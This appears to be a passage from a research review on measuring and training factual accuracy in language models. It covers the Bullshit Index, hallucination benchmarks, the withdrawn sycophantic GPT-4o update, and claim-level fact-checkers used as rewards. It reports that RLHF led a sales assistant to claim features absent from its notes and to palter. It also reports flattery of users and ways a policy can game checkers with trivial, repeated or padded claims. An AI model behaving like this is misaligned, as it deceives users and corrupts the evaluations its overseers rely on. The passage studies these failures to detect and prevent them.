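Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it presents the first two as true and the others as false, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it presents the first and last as true and the others as false, its average belief is 50% for both pairs, so the correlation is zero and the index is 1. A model that consistently lied would present only the last two as true and also score 0.01, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. A model that sincerely repeats its own mistakes also scores low, so a low index doesn't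 guarantee accuracy.

In the main experiment, the model was a sales assistant in a simulated shop. Users could see only the prices and asked whether a product had a certain feature. The assistant's notes listed the feature as present or absent, or left it out. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

| Feature in the assistant's notes | Claimed as present, before RLHF | Claimed as present, after RLHF |
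|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Across the three conditions, which had equal numbers of scenarios, the share of claims that matched the notes fell from 71% to 44% after training. The share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to over 80%, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's beliefs tracked the truth better than its claims did, and Liang and colleagues conclude that training made it less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

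An AI judge, o3-mini, also labeled four kinds of misleading wording in answers from the shop, BullshitEval (2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant) and a set of political prompts. The table shows the reported increases after RLHF.

| Wording | Meaning | Shop | BullshitEval | Political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent text with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague phrases that avoid a firm claim | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
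| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Empty rhetoric is the nearest of these to jargon without content, but the paper's examples are mostly sales talk, such as a car's "style, charm, and adventure". Empty rhetoric did no measurable harm to users' purchases in the shop before or after RLHF, possibly because shoppers ignore empty praise. That result may not carry over to medicine, where a patient who needs a yes or no can't get one from an empty answer. Paltering was the most harmful after RLHF, when its estimated harm to users nearly doubled.

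The labels are uncertain because human raters disagreed about them. Their agreement was 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority of raters in 70–90% of cases, but a majority is weak evidence when raters agree so little. The shop results in the first table are more reliable because they depend on comparing a claim with the notes.

The before-and-after comparison also used research versions of Llama, not models the public used. Liang and colleagues have no earlier versions of released models to compare. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o had indexes of 0.952 and 0.987 on BullshitEval, close to the maximum, but every scenario in this test had a known drawback that the assistant should disclose. A perfectly honest assistant would always disclose it, so its claims wouldn't vary and the correlation would be undefined. These two scores therefore can't show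 that the models were indifferent to the truth.

### Accuracy: how often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain, the questions cover fields such as health, law and engineering, and each has a short, exact answer, such as a name or a number. The model can't search for information, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

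$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of its answers were wrong.

Leading models differed widely in late 2026. The GPT-6.2 figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The two lowest rates come from its results page for the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before answering.

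| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers overall. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67 at maximum effort. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Dividing that 12% by the 21% it failed to get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, almost as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. But only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong, excluding partial answers.

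A low hallucination rate can be misleading, because a model that never answers would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model than the others, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%. Models with the same accuracy can differ in how often they guess. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

Guessing can change quickly between models from the same developer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because the firm revised the benchmark in October. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the new version drops questions that had become too easy and corrects faulty ones.

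AA-Omniscience does not measure jargon, because a one-word answer can't contain much of it and none of the scores depend on tone. It also can't show whether a longer answer omits something important. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test in the firm's coding index, because it was more likely to omit key facts.

The firm has a separate benchmark, AA-PersonalityBench, which covers 30 personality traits and 21 features of how models communicate, but not correctness. Comparing the two benchmarks could show whether models with a certain style guess more often, but finding out whether their false answers are the ones with the most technical wording would require checking accuracy and wording in the same text.

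### Review: the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The case involved flattery rather than jargon, but it shows that reviewers can sense a problem that metrics do not detect.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release. Automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some experienced staff who spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Several worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported flattery. The release checks included no test for flattery, so OpenAI had no measurement of it to weigh against the favourable results. The company decided to launch, and later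 called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI could tell from the reviewers' unease that something had changed, but not what. A sensible response is to measure the suspected problem. If reviewers find a new checkpoint oddly "professorial", for example, a developer could count its technical terms and fact-check a sample of its answers before release. OpenAI said it would consider blocking a launch over problems such as hallucination and personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good.

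One case can't show how reliable reviewers' impressions are. A company has little reason to report a reviewer's concern that proved unfounded, and Wen and colleagues showed that trained models can make wrong answers more convincing to reviewers. Flattery may also be easier to notice in conversation than a false claim about angiotensin II, which reads as smoothly as a true one.

### Why released models can't reveal the cause

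Overused academic words and confident guesses both occur in released models, but these observations don't show that the reward caused either. Models from different developers differ in training data, size, instructions and methods, any of which could affect wording or accuracy. The effort setting also matters, since Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

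Comparing two versions of one model removes some of these differences. Llama Base and Llama Instruct share their early training, but Instruct was also trained to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause of the new vocabulary because the other steps aren't known to have this effect. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't test the steps separately.

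Developers know much more than outsiders about how their models were trained, but they may still be unsure what caused a behavior. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. But each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI's early assessment was only that each "may have played a part" in the increased flattery.

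Open models could help identify which stage of training adds jargon without improving accuracy. Juzek and Ward recommend OLMo and Falcon, two model families with both base and instruction-trained versions, for further studies. If a developer also releases the checkpoints from just before and just after preference training, researchers could give both the same medical questions, count the technical terms and check the claims. If jargon increased but accuracy did not, that would suggest preference training was the cause. To show that a bias toward jargon in the reward was responsible, researchers would have to repeat preference training without that bias, as the experiments with planted biases did on a small scale.

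## Checking an answer claim by claim

Automated fact-checkers can do much of a manual review. They split an answer into short claims, look for evidence on each one, and count how many the evidence supports. The verdicts depend on what the claims assert, so a good checker can tell a true technical answer from a false one that uses nearly the same words.

Three checkers established claim-by-claim checking. *FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) scores model-written biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) covers other subjects by searching Google. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) skips statements that can't be verified.

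### From an answer to a score

All three go through roughly the same steps, with different choices at each.

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | Every statement | Every statement | Checkable statements only |
| Make each claim clear by itself | No | Separate rewriting step | While splitting |
| Discard claims | Irrelevant ones, in the human version | Irrelevant ones | Opinions, advice and fiction |
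| Find evidence | Wikipedia passages | Google, with queries written by a model | Google, with the claim as the query |
| Give a verdict | Supported or not | Supported or not | Supported or not |
| Combine the verdicts | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

A whole sentence is too large a unit to check. In Min's study, ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

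Each claim then has to make sense without the rest of the answer. "It is larger in people with high blood pressure" is useless as a search query until "it" is replaced with the thing it refers to. FActScore can skip this step because every claim in a biography concerns one person, whose Wikipedia article serves as the evidence. SAFE has a model rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. VeriScore gives its extractor the question and a few neighbouring sentences, so the extractor can fill in names and dates as it writes the claims.

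The list should leave out statements that nobody can check, such as opinions and metaphors, because counting them as unsupported would penalise the answer unfairly. SAFE's filter tests whether claims are relevant, not whether they can be checked. When Song and colleagues tried SAFE's extraction on five texts, the filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. VeriScore extracts only claims about an event or a state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. Three annotators compared lists from the two extractors and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. However, the comparison favoured VeriScore, because the researchers asked for the list with the least unverifiable content and left out SAFE's filter.

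VeriScore collects the titles and snippets of up to ten search results as evidence. A language model then decides whether they support every part of the claim and contradict none of it. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses a looser definition, counting a claim as supported if one passage clearly supports it, even if another source contradicts it.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

If an answer contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its factual precision is

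$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Precision ignores how much an answer tells the reader. One correct claim scores 100%, and 50 claims with a single mistake score 98%. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a measure of recall, which rises with the number of supported claims until it reaches a target $K$:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

They combine the two as a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

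$$F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The score is zero if the evidence supports no claims.

Suppose $K$ is 30 and an answer makes 24 claims, of which 18 are supported. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1@K is 0.67. A longer answer adds 12 claims, half of them unsupported. Precision falls to 0.67, but recall rises to 0.80 and F1@K to 0.73. The longer answer scores higher even though it has 12 unsupported claims instead of 6, so F1@K could fail to reveal the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues observed under medical rubrics.

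The choice of $K$ strongly affects the score. In *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 out of 100 with $K = 64$ and 66.4 with $K = 178$. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models make on a given kind of question. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims. Under either rule, adding a model that makes many claims can lower every other model's score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues found that changing the group of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. A developer comparing checkpoints should fix $K$ in advance.

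This kind of recall also counts true claims regardless of their importance. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead measure recall against a checklist of verified facts for each question. This can reveal missing facts, but someone has to compile the checklist.

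Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind precision: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. These hold reasonably well for biographies and Wikipedia. They are harder to accept in medicine, where studies conflict and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects more generally that a flat list of true-or-false checks can't represent the order or grouping of an answer's content. For example, instructions could pass every check with their steps in the wrong order.

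### Checking the blood-pressure answers

The plain and technical answers about exercise make the same five claims. The false answer keeps three of them and replaces the two about how exercise works. With $K = 5$, a checker that works correctly would give these results:

| Answer | Supported | Contradicted | No evidence either way | Precision | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
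| Technical | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| False | 3 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Empty, no claims extracted | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| Empty, one trivial claim extracted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.33 |

The false answer fails because of one claim, that angiotensin II reduces systemic vascular resistance. Any pharmacology textbook contradicts this, since the hormone narrows blood vessels. The related claim that exercise lowers blood pressure by raising angiotensin II depends on the same mistake. A search would probably find no source that addresses it directly, so the likely verdict is "no evidence either way". A reviewer can use these two verdicts to find the faulty sentence, but couldn't find it from a reward model's overall score.

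The empty answer is harder to score. VeriScore's extractor should find no claims to check in it, while an extractor that turns every sentence into claims might produce "exercise and blood pressure regulation are related", which is true and gives the answer 100% precision.

A model's measured precision can depend heavily on how answers without claims are counted. Amatya and colleagues tested a model that training had pushed towards one-word answers. Its precision on general factual questions was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when they were excluded.

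### What to report besides precision

Precision alone can't show why a policy's score changed. If precision falls from 90% to 75% during training, the policy may have started to invent mechanisms, or it may have added true but obscure details that a web search can't confirm. Only the invented mechanisms make the answers less accurate. A report should therefore give separate counts of the claims that the evidence supports, contradicts and leaves unsettled, and of any statements too vague or subjective to check.

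Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left 42% unsettled. VeriScore labels both contradicted and unsettled claims "unsupported", so a claim with that label is far more likely to be unsettled than contradicted.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators check 1,913 claims from Japanese answers, with medicine and health as the largest topic. The annotators found evidence supporting 49% of the claims and contradicting 13%, and too little information to judge 29%. The other 9% were opinions and similar statements that can't be true or false. The questions came from misleading social media posts, which may have made contradictions more common.

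A report should also give the average number of claims per answer and the share of questions the model declined to answer, as Min and colleagues recommend. The number of checkable claims per sentence would also help detect semantic hacking. In Song's test, GPT-4's biographies contained 2.1 such claims per sentence and its stories 0.03. If a policy's medical answers fell from two claims per sentence towards one while their technical vocabulary grew, the policy would be replacing information with empty wording, even if precision stayed at 90%.

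Counting every claim equally can still hide the most serious errors. Only a quarter of the claims in Niwa's data answered the question directly, and the rest were mostly background. An answer that gets the main point wrong and nine background facts right has a precision of 90%. Reporting accuracy separately for the claims that answer the question would expose such errors.

### How well checkers agree with people

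The original validation of FActScore showed that a checker's overall score can be accurate even when it misjudges individual claims. Human annotators agreed with each other on 88–96% of claims, depending on which model had written the biographies. The best automated versions came within two percentage points of the human score for each model. But a checker that wrongly accepts ten claims in a hundred and wrongly rejects ten others would get the score exactly right, even though a fifth of its verdicts were wrong. Min and colleagues found that the version using ChatGPT judged individual claims better but sometimes gave a less accurate score, because most of its mistakes were in the same direction.

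The best version of the checker also depended on which model wrote the text. One version was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for Perplexity AI, which used a search engine to write its answers. A checker validated on a starting model's plain answers might similarly become less accurate as training fills the answers with jargon.

Four newer tests date from 2026. Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims to audit VeriScore. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compared GPT-5-nano with two graduate students on 200 claims from FActScore's data. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts check central claims from AI-written research reports. Niwa and colleagues gave two commercial models the web page that the annotators had used to reach their verdict.

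| Test | Checker | Agreement with people | People's agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amatya and colleagues | VeriScore | 84% | 78% |
| *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* | GPT-5-nano | 77% | 73% |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | AI judge | 75% | – |
| Niwa and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 74% | – |
| Niwa and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | – |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because Niwa's models had to choose among three verdicts, which is harder than choosing between two. The 75% for research reports also leaves out one system whose claims confused the experts. Still, the checkers disagreed with people on roughly one in four or one in six claims, and two people often disagreed with each other at about the same rate.

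VeriScore was also too strict, whereas the judge of research reports was too lenient. VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but on only 65% of those it rejected. In the same study, an untrained Llama model scored 35% for precision on biographies. If VeriScore's error rates applied to all of the model's claims, the evidence would support about 57% of them. This correction is rough because the error rates come only from claims on which both annotators agreed. In 85% of its disagreements with the experts, the judge of research reports rated a claim fully supported and they did not.

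The contrast might arise because the two methods use different evidence. VeriScore rejects a claim if a web search finds no evidence for it, which happens with many true claims. A judge given the cited paper always has a text on the right subject, and may accept the shared subject as support.

Accuracy also varied with the importance of the claim. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 77% of background claims but only 67% of those that answered the question directly. GPT-5.1 had a smaller gap, 75% versus 71%, which could be due to chance.

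### Specialist text

Experts make many mistakes when they check specialist claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers to check AI-written reports in their own fields, which included public health and environmental engineering. The team hid some claims with known answers among the rest and planted an error in four-fifths of them. The experts judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly.

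Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 80%, so the experts must have missed many of the planted errors. If they accepted all the true claims, they caught only about half of the false ones.

Experts did much better at settling disputes. In each of four rounds, an AI agent challenged verdicts it disagreed with and submitted its evidence, and the expert decided which side had the better case. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. This suggests using a checker to find doubtful claims and experts to decide them. However, a wrong verdict that the agent agreed with would go unnoticed.

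None of these results covers medical or legal claims separately. Of the 85 questions in Niwa's benchmark, 24 are medical and only four are on justice and law, and the main results combine all topics. To detect semantic hacking in legal answers, a developer would have to validate the checker on legal claims.

### Errors that jargon makes likely

The most damaging error for this purpose is to split a claim so finely that the mistake is lost. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other. Similarly, an extractor could reduce the last sentence of the false blood-pressure answer to "exercise affects angiotensin II" and "exercise reduces systemic vascular resistance". Both might pass, while the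 false link between them would go unchecked. Extractors should therefore keep a mechanism's cause and effect in the same claim.

Showing the checker the whole answer would restore the lost context, but the rest of the answer could also bias the verdict. Niwa and colleagues tried this with four smaller open models, instructing them to judge only the target claim. All four became much less accurate. One of them had labelled 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim, its date and the deciding passage. With the question and full answer added, it labelled 93% as supported. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were affected much less. A weak checker apparently treats the surrounding answer as evidence, so a professional tone could influence its verdict.

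Rewriting a claim can also change the meaning of its technical terms. If the extractor shortens "systemic vascular resistance" to "resistance", a search may return pages about insulin resistance, which exercise also reduces, and the checker would accept the claim for the wrong reason. In contract law, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange. A model that rewrote "the agreement lacked consideration" as "nobody thought the agreement through" would check a different claim.

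Even a well-written technical claim may be hard to look up. Claims in explanatory answers averaged 12 words in Song's sample, compared with 7 in biographies, and search snippets seldom cover every part of a long claim. The researchers tried to resolve 15 claims that the snippets had left unsettled. Two were too vague to check. Reading a full web page confirmed one, and further searching found weak evidence against another. The other 11 stayed unsettled.

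The choice of source also affects the scores. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE and found that the counts from the two sources had a correlation of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But counts can be highly correlated even if one source always gives lower numbers. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed.

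Reading whole documents may make a checker more accurate. Huang and colleagues built one that searches for relevant papers, summarises them and then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on their benchmark of specialist claims. However, checking agents proposed revisions to the benchmark's labels, which may have favoured the new checker.

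A source can also share a keyword with a claim without supporting it. A page about hormones and exercise could mention angiotensin II, blood pressure and physical training in one paragraph without saying that the hormone lowers blood pressure. Mahmoud and colleagues found that AI judges make a similar mistake when they accept an answer because it covers the right topic. A citation in the answer doesn't establish that a claim is supported either. In Min's study, 36.0% of Perplexity AI's supported sentences had a citation, as did 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

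A developer can test for these problems before relying on a checker. One test is to take true technical claims, replace one term in each with a related but wrong one, and count how many the checker still accepts. Another is to submit the same true claims in plain and technical wording. If the checker rejects more of the technical versions, more jargon will look like lower accuracy even when the answers are equally accurate.

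### Trivial and repeated claims

A model with no added knowledge can raise its precision by stating the obvious or repeating itself. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write trivial statements and another to repeat easy facts, then compared both with the ordinary model.

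Their remedy, Core, selects which claims to count. It gives each claim $c$ a weight based on how surprising the claim is to someone who knows only trivial facts $h$ about the subject, such as that the person exists:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid h)$$

A claim that is 99% likely given the trivial facts has a weight of 0.01, while one that is 10% likely has a weight of 2.3. Core chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight, but never includes two claims if one implies the other. It also removes claims that follow from the trivial facts and limits how many selected claims can misstate the original sentence.

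The table shows factual precision with and without Core.

| Answers and checker | Core | Ordinary | Trivial | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | Without | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| Biographies, FActScore | With | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Medical questions, SAFE | Without | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| Medical questions, SAFE | With | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

Trivial biographies scored 29 points higher than ordinary ones without Core and 13 points lower with it. Jiang and colleagues also introduced errors into accurate biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the inaccurate biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but with Core their scores stayed below the originals'.

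Core could help with jargon in two ways. If an answer states one fact twice, first as "exercise causes vasodilation" and then as "exercise widens blood vessels", Core would count it once, provided that the model testing for implication recognises the synonyms. Core can also keep a claim about a mechanism whole. If two fragments of the claim are each 50% likely and the complete claim is 10% likely, the fragments have a combined weight of 1.4 and the complete claim has a weight of 2.3. Core therefore selects the complete claim, and the checker has to test the link between the fragments.

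The researchers measured how Core affected scores but did not compare the claims it selected with human judgements. Core lowered the ordinary medical score by 12 points, which could mean that it removed easy true claims or that it discarded useful ones.

A model can also inflate its score with true claims that are irrelevant to the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that answers every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article, which would score very well on both precision and detail. Amatya and colleagues had a language model remove irrelevant claims, which lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on general questions for models that wrote long answers. The true effect is probably smaller, because only 55% of the claims the filter removed were actually irrelevant.

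### Do search tools improve AI judges?

A developer might not need a separate fact-checking score if an AI judge could search for evidence before choosing between two answers. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* by inserting factual errors into one long answer in each pair. Their judge split both answers into claims, checked the claims with a version of SAFE, and chose an answer after seeing the results.

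With a short prompt, GPT-4o chose the accurate answer 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt that told it to write its own answer first, it chose the accurate answer 78% of the time without any search and 80% with it. A better prompt alone therefore gave most of the tool's benefit. Non-expert human annotators chose the accurate answer 77% of the time, excluding the 18% of their judgements that were ties.

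Newer models also benefit from evidence. On Niwa's benchmark, which reports the average F1 across the three verdicts (1 is perfect), GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 without sources and 0.70 with a set of web pages to choose from. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 0.60 to 0.71. These models judged single claims, so the result doesn't show how much search would improve their choice between two complete answers.

In the final step of Findeis's method, the judge weighs everything it has seen, including the style of both answers, so it can still disregard the facts. A judge that strongly prefers technical wording could read that angiotensin II raises blood pressure and choose the false answer anyway. Findeis and colleagues did not vary jargon, but a developer could test for this bias with a matched pair of answers in which only the technical one contains the error.

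### Time, money and searches

The cost of human checking depends heavily on the standard of evidence. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per claim, for checks against Wikipedia. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators to search preselected web pages, or roughly $85 per answer at 11 claims each.

Automated checking was slow and fairly expensive at first. Song estimated that SAFE took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one at a time with GPT-4. Running VeriScore with commercial models cost $1,038 for 400 answers from GPT-4o, so the team also trained open models to do the work. Those took about four hours on one graphics processor to extract the claims from 400 answers, and about two hours to check 10,000 claims.

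Chen and colleagues ran VeriScore's steps in parallel on a pool of 70-billion-parameter models and cut the average time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. At that speed, checking a sample of 99 answers with 20 claims each takes about eight minutes. A human reviewer spending five minutes per claim would need 165 hours.

Parallel processing doesn't reduce the number of searches. VeriScore makes one search per claim, so the sample needs 1,980 searches for each checkpoint. SAFE can search several times per claim. Even with the three-round cap that Jiang and colleagues used in their tests, it could triple the total.

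Repeating the check costs more, but some repetition is worth the expense. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's extraction twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A developer who runs the checker only once on each checkpoint could mistake that variation for a change in the policy.

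## Fact-checking inside the training loop

When a fact-checker only tests a finished model, its mistakes do not affect what the model writes. If developers use the checker's score as the training reward, the model learns to write whatever the checker accepts, including false claims that it misses.

The checker can then become less accurate even though nobody changes it. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary false claims, but 60% of false mechanisms built from the right keywords, like the one about angiotensin II. If these mechanisms make up a tenth of all false claims, the checker accepts about 10% of false claims overall. If training raises their share to half, it accepts about a third. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robots, describes the same shift and warns that accuracy figures measured before training stop being valid.

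There is still a strong argument for checking facts during training. Many scorers reward jargon because they judge an answer by the general impression it gives. A claim checker should give a plain answer and a technical one the same score if they make the same claims, which removes the incentive for jargon. A test after training can only show that the policy has already learned to use it. But even with a claim checker, the policy may learn other ways to score well, such as padding, vagueness or silence.

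### Precision, detail and relevance

The simplest factuality reward is factual precision, which a model can raise by making fewer claims. If the reward also favors detail, the model can add correct facts that don't answer the question. Chen and colleagues at Meta asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that it had few details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

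The team's reward therefore has three terms:

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\, w$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. The value of $w$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much the reward depends on detail and relevance.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, first on its own most accurate answers and then with this reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o made the comparisons in the last column.

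| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
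| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone lowered the number of claims per answer from about 46 to 40 but raised the number of supported claims. The "+1" in the formula may partly explain this increase. The team added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that an answer with a single true claim earns only 0.5, while one with ten true claims earns 0.91. GPT-4o still preferred the starting model's answers, apparently because some of the new claims were irrelevant.

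The relevance term fixed this but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The detail term helped so little that the team left it out of their main model. With $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30 to 38 true claims adds only about 0.002 points to the reward, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the result in the third row.

The team used different models to check facts in training and in testing, but both checkers followed the VeriScore method and searched Google. Nobody checked the answers by hand, and the team acknowledges that the policy may have learned the quirks of this kind of checker.

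### Paying only when nothing is contradicted

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) replaced the graded score with a binary one. For each training question, they collected up to ten web pages in advance. During training, a search program picks the passages closest to the policy's answer, and a 32-billion-parameter model compares the whole answer with them. The reward is 0 if this model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

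The four answers about exercise and blood pressure show how the two rewards differ. The graded reward here is $S/(T+1)$, without the other terms.

| Answer | Graded reward | Binary reward, contradiction found | Binary reward, no passage on angiotensin II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Technical | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| False | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither reward favours the technical wording. The binary reward penalises the false answer more, but only if the search finds a passage that contradicts it. It also gives the full reward to the empty answer, which contradicts nothing. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages empty answers, because the starting model seldom writes them.

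The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each reward and with a third from an AI judge of general quality. In AlpacaEval, shown in the fourth column, an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests. The last column averages ten tests of other skills, including AlpacaEval, mathematics and coding.

| Training reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten skills tests |
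|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| AI judge of quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training on the quality judge's scores raised the share of unsupported claims in long answers, while training on either factuality reward lowered it by more than 20 points. This comparison is the clearest evidence that a factuality reward can prevent a loss of accuracy that training on a quality judge's scores would allow. In one example, correcting the only factual error in an answer raised the quality judge's score by just 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

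The binary reward made answers shorter, mostly by removing errors. The average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per 100 questions, and right answers fell from about 20 to 18. When the researchers told the model to always answer, it did as well as before, so it had not lost knowledge.

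The drop in AlpacaEval score under the graded reward is less conclusive. The researchers describe that reward only as VeriScore, so it may have lacked Meta's relevance term, which had prevented a similar drop. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the graded reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 3 points. The researchers also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any skills test, which partly explains why the binary model kept its skills.

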